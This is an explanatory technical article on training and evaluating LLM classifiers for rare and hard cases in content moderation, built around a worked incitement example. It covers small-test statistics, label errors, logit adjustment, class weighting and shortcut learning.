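# Direct Preference Optimization and supervised fine-tuning for LLM classifiers on hard and rare cases

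## What an LLM classifier does, and which cases are hard or rare

An LLM classifier is a large language model that outputs one label from a fixed set, with or without a written explanation. In content moderation, the classifier takes a post and outputs whether it breaks a platform's rules. In clinical triage, it takes a patient's message and outputs how soon a clinician should look at it. When one model grades another, the input is a question with one or more answers, and the label is a score or the name of the better answer.

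In all three jobs, the cases that matter most are often rare. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky, and human annotators judged 2.7% of them unsafe. A program that labeled every post safe would have been right 97.3% of the time. Bluesky's own moderation system raised no false alarms on that sample but caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. Supervised fine-tuning, Direct Preference Optimization and reinforcement learning are ways to train a model to do better on such cases.

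### From prompt to label

An LLM classifier takes a prompt as input. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta build the prompt by joining an instruction, the policy and the content end to end. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and more than 26,000 in Meta's. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for an open-weight moderation model, recommends a much shorter policy with definitions, criteria for both violating and safe content, and four to six brief borderline examples.

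Older classifiers work without the policy text. Developers train them on thousands of labelled examples, from which the classifiers infer the rules, and have to retrain them when the policy changes. With the policy in the prompt, a developer can change the rules by editing the text. However, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it works from the policy alone.

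A language model produces its output in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. A label token represents the classifier's verdict. The video-moderation system in *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) has two label tokens, Yes and No, and computes its score by applying softmax to those two logits alone. *TaoSR1* (Dong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does the same with the tokens "1" to "4", which grade how well a product on the shopping site Taobao matches a search.

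Labels that span several tokens need more care. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, names its categories S1, S2 and so on, and splits "S1" into the tokens "S" and "1". Every category starts with "S", so only the number distinguishes them. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) uses the probability of the final token in place of the label's probability.

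Many classifiers also write a rationale, the reasoning text before or after the label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform pipeline in which the model returns a label, a brief reason and a confidence. The rationale's position matters because a model computes each token's probability from all the text before it. If the rationale comes first and concludes that the post is a violation, it leaves little uncertainty about the label token, and Liu and colleagues found that such probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. If the label comes first, its probability depends only on the prompt, but the rationale cannot help the model reach the label.

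### A running example

Suppose a platform's moderation model has three labels. "No violation" is correct for 80% of posts, "derogatory" for 15% and "incitement" for 5%. One of the incitement posts reads: "They'll all be at the community centre on Friday at six. Bring what you need." It contains no slur or explicit threat, and on its own it could be about a choir rehearsal. But it is a reply in a thread where other users are calling for an attack on a religious group that meets there, and annotators who see the thread agree that it is incitement.

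If each label is a single token, the model might compute logits for the community-centre post of 1.79 for "no violation", 1.10 for "derogatory" and 0 for "incitement". Raising *e* to those powers gives roughly 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The most probable label, "no violation", is wrong.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to that of one wrong label, here ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. A negative value means that the wrong label is more probable, and zero means that the two are equally probable. The log-odds equal the difference between the two labels' logits (0 − 1.79), so the logit for "derogatory" does not affect them.

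A loss is the number that training minimizes. The most common loss for labels is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, which is 2.30 for this post and 0.02 for an easy post whose correct label already has probability 0.98. Suppose training shifts the three probabilities to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The loss drops from 2.30 to 0.92, and the log-odds of the correct label against "no violation" rise to −0.22. Both numbers have improved, but the model still outputs "no violation" because that label still has the highest probability.

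Accuracy can hide the failure. In the platform's usual proportions, a sample of 1,000 posts would contain 800 with no violation, 150 derogatory posts and 50 incitement posts. A model that labels the first 950 correctly but never outputs "incitement" is 95% accurate, even though it misses all 50 incitement posts. If retraining enabled it to catch five of them without adding errors elsewhere, accuracy would rise to 95.5%. That 0.5-point gain is smaller than the standard error of about 0.7 points for a random sample of that size.

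Dong and colleagues started from a model that, after ordinary fine-tuning, was 75% accurate on a test set of difficult searches. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82 out of 100 on the "excellent" grade and 33 on the "related" grade, which appears to make up about 5% of the set.

### What "hard" can mean

A hard case is an input that the current model labels wrongly, or labels inconsistently when someone samples its output several times. The definition is relative to a model, so a case can stop being hard as training goes on. Dong and colleagues sampled five outputs per input from their model at an early stage of training. All five were correct for 64.1% of inputs, some but not all for 22.2%, and none for 13.7%. On the first count over a third of the inputs were hard, but the last two groups call for different treatment, since in the 13.7% the model had produced no correct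 output of its own to learn from. (Liu and colleagues keep the word "hard" for that last group and call the mixed one "disagreement", meaning disagreement among the model's samples and not among people.)

A long-tail case is an input from a rare class, or of a rare kind within a common class. Long-tail cases aren't always hard. For example, a post that openly tells people to burn a building down belongs to the 5%, but most models would probably label it correctly.

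People use "hard" for at least five problems, which have different remedies. One is that a class is rare. If a team labels 2,000 randomly chosen posts for training, about 100 will be incitement, and together they may affect the average loss much less than the other 1,900 do. These posts may be easy to classify, but there are too few of them, so the team can collect more or give more weight to the ones it has.

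A rare kind of input within a common class is harder to notice, because it has no label of its own. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The model's AUC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.87. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a chest drain, which is the usual treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, who were the ones in danger. This evidence comes from images, but slurs could cause the same problem in text. If most incitement posts in the training data contain a slur, a model can do well on the class by detecting slurs, and it could then miss the community-centre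 post, which has none.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives some theoretical reason to think that such gaps are not always inherent in the data. It separates inherent hardness, the lowest worst-group error that any model could reach, from imbalance, where training for average performance underserves small groups. In its example for linear models, accuracy on the worst-served group falls towards zero under ordinary training as the rare groups shrink, but stays close to perfect when training targets the worst group. The example shows only that the training objective can cause a low score on a rare group, since it was built to make that point and language models are not linear.

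A borderline input is so close to a boundary in the policy that a small change of wording would change its label. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's full policy to two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, Qwen often applied the label "porn" to adult content that Gemma labelled "sexual" or "figurative". There may be no deep fact about where one category ends and the next begins, but the policy's owner can decide, and the input then has a correct label. OpenAI's guide therefore advises policy writers to avoid words like "usually" and to state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict.

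Other inputs are far from the line between two labels but are still hard, because the rule has several conditions and exceptions. On Taobao, a search for the phone "Mate50" that returns a "Mate50 Pro" counts as "related", but a search for "Mate50 Pro" that returns a "Mate50" is a "mismatch". Each step is easy, but a model that only measures how similar the two names are will get one of the pair wrong. The version of Bluesky's policy that Majumdar and colleagues assembled has 177 rules, including exceptions. When Gemma labelled a post "rude" and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions.

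Inputs on which annotators disagree are another kind of hard case. Some of this disagreement is error. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes slips of attention from human label variation, where people give their best judgement and more than one answer is plausible. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) lists some sources of variation in hate speech, including sarcasm, a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, and a phrase that one group accepts and another finds offensive. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) adds differences in annotators' values, which careful reading will not remove.

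Annotators disagree much more on some datasets than on others. Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and equals 1 when annotators always agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, and 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in text. Majumdar and colleagues reached 0.81 on their Bluesky posts, but the annotators were two of the paper's authors applying a single platform's labels.

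The usual practice is to train on the annotators' majority label. Suppose that three in five of all possible annotators would label a post "derogatory" and the rest "no violation". A random panel of five would then have a "no violation" majority about 32% of the time. The stored label therefore depends partly on who was on the panel, and training on it alone treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) separated out posts where the minority was between a third and a half of the annotators. They did not score models on the majority label for these posts, calling that task "ill-defined", and instead tested whether a model could predict the split.

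Such inputs can still have a correct label, because a platform can define "correct" as whatever its policy team rules. Liu and colleagues report that policy makers at Meta label a few hundred examples to set the standard before anyone else starts labeling. A ruling settles what the model should output, but it may still be hard to predict from the text of the post. If nobody has the authority to rule, or nobody has used it, the model may have nothing to learn except what share of labelers chose each label.

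The community-centre post belongs to a rare class and is an unusual example of that class. Judging it takes several steps: working out who "they" are, what the thread is calling for, and whether the reply contributes to it. The case is not disputed when the prompt includes the thread. Without it, annotators would probably also disagree, and the remedy would be to restore the thread, because training cannot supply information missing from the input.

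### Three kinds of training data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a correct output for each input and raises the probability of that output. For the community-centre post, the correct output is "incitement", perhaps with a rationale written by a person or a stronger model.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs, each consisting of one input with a better and a worse output. It raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Here, the better output could be "incitement" and the worse one "no violation", which the model currently outputs.

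Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to score the model's own outputs, and it makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The score can be as simple as 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements.

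## Testing on hard and rare cases before any training

A team that plans to train a classifier should build its test first. It needs the test to compare SFT, DPO and RL on the cases it cares about, and to check whether a well-prompted model does just as well with no training. The training data must exclude the test items, near-copies of them, and other replies from the same threads, because a model can memorise them.

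### How many rare items a test needs

Recall is the share of a class's items that the model labels correctly. If a test contains 40 incitement posts and the model finds 24, its recall on the test is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for its recall on all incitement posts runs from about 45% to 74%. If the model found 240 out of 400, the interval would narrow to between 55% and 65%.

Forty is a realistic number of examples for a rare category. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, collected 1,400 texts for a moderation benchmark. Of these, 575 contain insults, but only 40 concern disability and 34 concern drug abuse.

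The interval above is a Wilson interval. For a share *p* of *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If the model finds all 40 posts, the textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), has zero width, which would imply certainty. The Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 items and found that the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson intervals for tests of 15 to 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals, which resample the data.

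A random sample would need about 4,000 posts to yield 200 from a class that makes up 5%. Searching for them takes less work, but it finds only posts that match the query. A search for slurs would miss the community-centre post, so at least some of the rare items should come from random sampling.

Adding rare items to a test also changes precision, the share of flagged posts that are flagged correctly. Suppose a model finds 60% of incitement and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. In the platform's usual mix, 1,000 posts include 50 incitement posts. The model flags 30 of these and 19 others, so its precision is 61%. On a test with 200 incitement posts and 800 others, its precision is 88%. The team can correct for this by weighting each class to its usual share. The same effect may explain part of the gap between two published scores for Gemma 4 working from a full policy. *Benchmarking System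 One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) lists an F1 of 52 on random posts and 92 on posts that moderators had already acted on.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose training raises recall from 24 of the 40 posts to 30. Both models were tested on the same posts, so the overlap between the new interval, 60% to 86%, and the old one is a poor guide to whether recall improved. McNemar's test uses only the posts that one model got right and the other got wrong, and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least this unevenly.

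If training fixed six posts and broke none, the p-value is 0.016. If it fixed eight and broke two, the net gain is the same but the p-value is 0.065. (These are "mid-p" values, which Arawjo recommends for small tests. They add the probability of every more lopsided split to half the probability of one exactly this lopsided.)

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items a paired test needs. For items that are simply right or wrong, an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the 5% level takes about

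7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*² items,

where *g* is the gain and *d* is the share of items on which exactly one model is right. For a 10-point gain in recall, with the models differing on 20% of the incitement posts, that is about 150 incitement posts. Testing each model on its own separate sample would take about 350 per model. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many items.

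The formula assumes independent items, and replies from one thread are not independent. When Kotawala grouped one benchmark's questions by subject, the number of pairs of neighbouring ranks it could not separate rose from four of nine to six. Taking one post per thread avoids most of this problem. Averaging several runs of each model per item removes some of the randomness in the output. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that, on a 164-item test, averaging cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

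Comparing every pair of methods among prompting, SFT, DPO and RL takes six comparisons. If all four methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of finding at least one falsely significant difference at the 5% level would be about 26%, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold.

### The metrics, computed once

In the running example of 1,000 posts, the model that never outputs "incitement" might label 40 of the 50 incitement posts "no violation" and the other 10 "derogatory". F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either is low.

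| Class | Posts | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 800 | 100% | 95.2% | 0.98 |
| Derogatory | 150 | 100% | 93.8% | 0.97 |
| Incitement | 50 | 0% | none flagged | 0 |

Accuracy is still 95%, but macro-F1, the plain average of the three F1 scores, is only 0.65 because incitement counts as much as "no violation". On GMP, Dong and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.54 and a micro-F1 of 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, which gives common classes more weight.

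These numbers use only the label that the model outputs. Two other measures use the probability it gives to one class. Suppose the team sorts the same posts by their probability of "incitement" and flags every post above a threshold:

| Lowest probability flagged | Posts flagged | Incitement among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 36% |
| 0.15 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 60% |
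| 0.05 | 200 | 45 | 22.5% | 90% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 100% |

Recall at 90% precision is 36%, since the highest threshold finds 18 of the 50 posts and nine in ten of its flags are correct. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) covers all thresholds by multiplying each increase in recall by the precision at that threshold and adding the results, which gives 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.225 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.54. A random ordering would score about 0.05. So the model ranks incitement fairly well even though it never outputs the label, and a different threshold would recover some of these posts without training. The community-centre post, which scores 0.1, is flagged only when the threshold drops to 0.05, where more than three in four flags are false.

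Recall at 90% precision is the less stable of the two. One more false alarm among the top 20 posts would lower precision there to 85%, and that threshold would no longer qualify. Recall at 90% precision also depends heavily on how the model spreads its probabilities. On one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a model had a PR-AUC of 0.77 but a recall of only 0.05 at 90% precision. When they had the same model give a first label, answer narrower questions and then give a final label, PR-AUC rose to 0.89 and recall to 0.59.

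### Sorting items by repeated sampling

A metric measures how often the model fails but doesn't identify which failures training could fix. Repeated sampling, as in the Taobao example, helps to find them. Liu and colleagues sampled six outputs for each of 677 training examples, two at each of three levels of sampling randomness. They report 76 examples as always wrong, 61 as mixed and 566 as always right. These counts add up to 703, not 677. The last was probably 540, which would fit both the total and the paper's other figures.

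If the model is always right on an item, it has probably mastered that item. Such items still belong in the test, because training can make the model start getting them wrong.

A mixed result suggests that the model can produce the correct label, but not reliably. Sometimes a vote among samples is enough to fix this. For one of Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned models, a single output was correct 72% of the time, while at least half of 32 outputs were correct on 77% of items. With only two labels, though, a model that guesses at random will also produce mixed results, so it's worth reading some of the rationales.

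If the model is always wrong, it may lack some knowledge, such as the meaning of a coded phrase. The input may also lack context, as the community-centre post does without its thread. Or the model may be right and the label wrong.

Which group a case falls into depends on the number of samples. In the running example, the model gives the community-centre post a 0.1 probability of "incitement". Six samples would all miss that label 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and the post would then look like a case of missing knowledge. Thirty-two samples would all miss it only 3% of the time.

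### Why the always-wrong items need new labels

*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. The share among always-wrong items can be much higher. Suppose 40 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the model consistently gives the true answer on 36 of those items. Those 36 count as always wrong because the true answer doesn't match the label. If the model also consistently fails on 60 correctly labeled items, 36 of the 96 always-wrong items, or 38%, have a bad label. Training on those 36 would teach the model to replace right answers with wrong ones.

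*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares the stored labels of 1,065 test items with labels from an independent model. The two sets differed on 37 items. A small classifier was wrong on 39.9% of those and 12.2% of the rest, but the 37 items accounted for only 11% of its errors. Most of the other errors were probably the classifier's own, unless both labellers made the same mistake. However, these were errors on a single output, and the share of bad labels could be higher among items that a stronger model gets wrong every time.

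The labels have to be checked before training, because a model that has memorised a wrong label will predict that label, and its predictions no longer reveal the error. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, examined image classifiers that had memorised nearly all of their wrong labels. Estimates based on the models' predictions or internal features recovered at most 6% of the true error rate. The paper's method, which uses each example's gradient (the change it would make to the model's weights), recovered 54% to 96%, but checking the labels before training is simpler.

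The new annotator should see the post, its context and the policy, but neither the old label nor the model's answer. If the two annotators disagree, the policy's owner can decide. Some items will have no single best answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found this to be one of three recurring sources of bad benchmark labels. These items shouldn't count as right or wrong in a test.

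In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a way to find ambiguities in the policy itself. They had a model reword the policy, labelled the same posts under both versions and reviewed only the mismatches. They then revised the policy and repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

Relabelling can also introduce new errors, as *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out. In a test set, correcting only the labels that a model disagrees with can also bias its score, because these corrections can raise the score but never lower it. The team should therefore also re-annotate a random sample of the items where the model agrees with the label.

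A language model is a cheap second annotator, but its labels can't simply replace human ones. Three models labelled GMP, with humans deciding when all three disagreed. One of those models, Claude Sonnet 4, was also among the highest scorers on GMP. Arawjo's simulations show that comparisons based only on a model's scores can produce false positives even when the model agrees closely with humans. Researchers can correct for this by having people label a random subset, estimating the model's average error on it and subtracting that error from the result.

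### The baseline that training has to beat

A trained classifier has to outperform a current model that is prompted with the written policy and tested on the same items. OpenAI reports that prompting with a policy works especially well when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, which is usually the case for a rare class.

Prompted models still leave a lot of room for improvement. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts a model as correct on an input only if it gives the right label under all of several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of inputs, the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking on 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool, on 52.2%. The measure is strict, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would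 score only 47%.

Results vary widely by class. *BELLS-O* (2026) tests 100 harmful items in each of eleven categories, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model detected between 71.2% and 98.6% of the items in each category. In CoPE's tests, prompted GPT-4o found 93% of self-harm content but only 17% of harassment. GPT-4o is an old model, and the company that published the tests has a competing classifier, but newer models also do poorly on some classes. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports a recall of only about 0.45 on identity attacks for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also reports less stable results on labels with ambiguous definitions.

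Prompted models also perform poorly when a policy departs from ordinary norms. GMP includes esports chat rules that permit most insults. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.51 under those rules, compared with 0.72 under rules for shopping reviews, which forbid insults.

A specialised safety model isn't necessarily a stronger baseline. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports that a small model that accepts any policy scored an F1 of 91.3% on its developers' own test. Majumdar and colleagues tried it with Bluesky's policy and found that such models kept high recall but flagged too many harmless posts. They also found that specialised models did no better overall than general-purpose ones.

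The baseline needs some tuning, or training will look more effective than it is. More reasoning doesn't always help. Turning off DeepSeek-v3.1's thinking mode raised its macro-F1 on GMP from 0.47 to 0.57. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models by 0.03 when the rules varied with the context, but made almost no difference on average when the task was to name every violation in a text. The team should try such variants on a separate validation set and run only the best one on the test set.

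If the platform revises its rules often, some test items should also have labels under a changed policy. In *Case as Judge* (2026), which sorts posts into four risk levels, a fine-tuned model's average recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6% after a policy change. When a model was instead prompted with fixed examples, its recall on the middle-risk class fell from 63.4% to 47.0%.

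## Supervised fine-tuning and where it fails

DPO and RL usually start from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the failures of SFT carry over to them.

### From labelled posts to a trained model

A team first turns each labelled post into a prompt and a target output. The prompt should match the one the model will receive in production, so the prompt for the community-centre post should include the thread.

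The team also has to decide whether the target includes a rationale. If it doesn't, the annotators' existing labels are enough, and the model can give its verdict in one token. A rationale lets the model work through several conditions before it reaches a label, which may help with a post like this one. But the rationales have to be written, often by another language model. *VCORE* (2025) warns that model-written rationales often contain false or irrelevant tokens. In some published systems, adding rationales to SFT lowered accuracy.

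Training then minimises a loss. For a prompt *x* and a target with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the SFT loss is

−log *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − … − log *P*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

If the target is a single label token, only the first term remains, and the loss for the community-centre post is the 2.30 from the running example. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves the weights a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Many teams use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones.

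The team saves copies of the model during training and picks one using a validation set, separate from both the training data and the final test set. Average loss mostly reflects the common class, so macro-F1 or recall on incitement is a better basis for the choice. With only 40 incitement posts in the validation set, these measures are noisy. If ten independent copies all had a true recall of 60%, the best of them would score about 72% by chance. Copies from one training run resemble each other, which makes this bias smaller, but the team still needs to score the chosen copy on the test set.

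### How hard each example pushes

With two labels, let *p* be the probability of the correct one and *m* its log-odds, so that *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The loss is −log *p*, and its slope with respect to *m* is −(1 − *p*). The size of this slope, 1 − *p*, determines how strongly an example pushes *m* up during training. It is 0.99 for a confident mistake with 1% on the correct label and 0.05 for a well-learned example with 95%, so one such mistake counts as much as about 20 well-learned examples.

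*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the gradient on each logit, for any number of tokens, as the token's probability, minus one if the token is correct. For the community-centre post, training pushes the logit for "incitement" up by 0.9 and the logits for "no violation" and "derogatory" down by 0.6 and 0.3. If training could add those amounts to the logits directly, the probability of "incitement" would rise from 0.1 to 0.31 after one step and to 0.56 after two.

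In practice, all posts share the same weights, so their pushes can cancel. Suppose 100 posts look alike to the model, but 20 are incitement and 80 are not. The total push towards "incitement" is 20(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the probability of "incitement", and the push away from it is 80*p*. These balance at *p* = 0.2, so the model outputs "no violation" for all 100. Further training will change nothing until the model learns a feature that separates the two groups.

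Cancellation can also stop a model from finding such a feature. In *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, Bui and Wang (2026) examined a run in which RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, ended up giving every input the same label. In 90% of training steps, the gradients from correctly and wrongly classified examples pointed in opposing directions. Their method shrinks the gradients from the correctly classified examples. Across six language tasks, it raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 85.8% and cut the average standard deviation between random seeds from 11.1 points to 1.4. The tasks didn't test rare classes, so the gain may not transfer to them. But the spread between seeds is a good reason to repeat a failed run with a different seed before blaming the data.

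### Base rates

A calibrated model's probabilities match the real frequencies. On the example platform, 5% of posts are incitement and 80% have no violation, so before the model reads a post, the odds of incitement against no violation are 1 to 16. The evidence in the post multiplies those odds, so the model gives incitement the higher probability only if that evidence is more than 16 times as likely in an incitement post as in a post with no violation.

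Suppose that naming a time and place in an angry thread is ten times as likely in an incitement post as in one with no violation. The odds of incitement rise to 10 to 16, and the model still outputs "no violation". This label gives the fewest errors, because 16 of every 26 such posts have no violation. It is the wrong choice only if missing incitement does more harm than a false alarm.

Logit adjustment removes the advantage that common classes get from their frequency. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit. For the community-centre post, this changes the logits for "no violation", "derogatory" and "incitement" from 1.79, 1.10 and 0 to 2.01, 3.00 and 3.00. "No violation" now ranks last, but the other two labels tie because the adjustment adds no information about what the post means.

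The adjustment also causes more false alarms. When it is applied in full, the model predicts "incitement" over "no violation" whenever the evidence favours incitement at all. Among posts where the evidence only just favours it, only about one in 17 would be incitement. A team can limit the false alarms by multiplying the adjustment by a factor τ, chosen on the validation set.

Menon and colleagues tested the method on images. In one dataset, the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. The full adjustment lowered the balanced error, the average of the classes' error rates, from 27.2% to 22.6%, and the best value of τ lowered it to 19.1%. Balanced error favors this method because it depends on recall in each class and not on precision, so a team that judges its model by macro-F1 may want a smaller adjustment.

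The same correction can be made during training, by adding the log frequencies to the logits inside the loss and leaving them out at prediction time. On all four of Menon and colleagues' image datasets, this did slightly better than applying the full adjustment afterwards. Doing both would apply the correction twice. If "incitement" and "no violation" are the only labels and a post has equal logits for them, the ordinary push is 0.5 whichever label is correct. With the adjusted loss, the push is 0.94 if the post is incitement and 0.06 if it is not. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) also describes this larger gradient for rare-class examples at equal logits.

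Class weights are an older remedy. They multiply each example's loss by one over its class frequency, which is 20 for incitement and 1.25 for no violation. In theory they lead to the same optimum as logit adjustment, but Menon and colleagues point out that they have little effect on a model that can fit its training data perfectly, because 20 times a loss of zero is still zero. A large language model can probably fit a few hundred rare posts that well, so class weights may matter less as training goes on. For an incitement post, the logit-adjusted loss reaches the same low value only when the log-odds of incitement over "no violation" are 2.8 higher, so it leaves a wider margin.

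Resampling has roughly the same effect as class weights. Cutting every class down to 50 posts would discard 850 of 1,000. When a text can have several labels, removing examples of a common label may also remove examples of a rare one. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that expresses both a common and a rare emotion. Repeating the incitement posts avoids discarding data but makes the model more likely to memorise them. Language models can write additional examples, though these help only if they are varied and fit the label. After any resampling, the model's probabilities reflect the new mix of classes, so the team has to convert them back to the platform's usual mix.

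Changing the balance between labels can't fix a model that ranks posts badly. With two labels, adjusting a trained model's logits adds the same constant to every post's log-odds. The order of the posts doesn't change, so recall at 90% precision stays the same. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) reports this problem in language models trained on database records. In one task, 5% of the training examples were positive, and on such data the models usually had high accuracy but low AUC. The paper used focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by a class weight and by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. With γ = 2, (1 − *p*)^γ is 0.81 when *p* is 10% and 0.0025 when *p* is 95%.

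Logit adjustment also assumes that the class frequencies correctly describe the model's bias. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates the bias from the model's own average predictions, which raised image classifiers' accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Logit adjustment further assumes that incitement in production resembles incitement in the training data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) found that this assumption tends to fail for rare classes after a team retrains all of a model's weights. The training examples of a rare class end up close together in the model's internal representation, while its test examples remain scattered.

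### Rare concepts may need more examples

Part of a model's bias comes from pretraining. A model that has read many messages about choir rehearsals and few coded calls to violence may start fine-tuning with a strong preference for the innocent reading. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "prior barrier" *B* as the logarithm of how many times more support pretraining gives the strongest rival concept than the correct one. The paper models SFT as Bayesian updating, in which each example adds evidence against the rivals.

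In this model, above a certain minimum sample size, a positive barrier adds at most 8*B*/ε to the number of examples sufficient to learn the concept, where ε is the average evidence per example against the hardest rival. If pretraining favours the rival 16 to 1 and ε is 0.1, that is at most about 220 more examples. The bound relies on idealised assumptions, but it shows why two classes with equal counts may need different amounts of data, and why examples that separate the correct reading from its closest rival are more useful than typical ones.

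Wang and colleagues turned this into PASS, a method for choosing training data. It groups reference examples into concepts and estimates each concept's barrier by comparing the model's representations of correct and incorrect answers. It then gives more of the training budget to concepts with high barriers. In their experiments, they selected 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,932 to fine-tune Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They scored the models by their average over five general benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, truthfulness and question answering in several languages.

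With 5,000 examples, PASS scored 51.5 on Mistral and the best of seven rival methods scored 50.6. On Qwen with 10,000 examples, PASS and random selection both scored 65.6. PASS beat an equal split of the budget across benchmarks by 0.26 to 0.56 points. These differences are small. Changing the strength of the method's penalty for redundant examples moved the Mistral score by up to 0.75 points, and a single question in the 200-question mathematics test is worth 0.1 points of the average. The paper gives only overall scores, so the experiments don't show that the gains came from rare concepts. None of the benchmarks resembles moderation. The theory is a reason to collect more of the rare kinds of post for a classifier, but the experiments add little evidence for doing so.

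### Shortcuts

A shortcut, such as relying on the slurs mentioned earlier, can survive training because it lowers the loss on most of a class. Suppose 90 of 100 incitement posts in the training data contain a slur. Once the model associates slurs with incitement, it might give the correct label a probability of 0.95 on those 90 posts and still only 0.1 on the other ten. For each post, the gradient on the correct label's logit has a magnitude of one minus that probability, so the total is 4.5 for the 90 posts and 9 for the ten. The ten posts therefore still influence training, but the model can reduce their loss either by learning what incitement is or by memorising them, and memorising them won't help it classify new incitement posts without slurs.

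Class weights don't solve this, because they scale the gradients from both groups equally. The model needs training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as posts that quote a slur to report it, and incitement posts without any slur. Annotators have to suspect the shortcut before they can find or write these examples.

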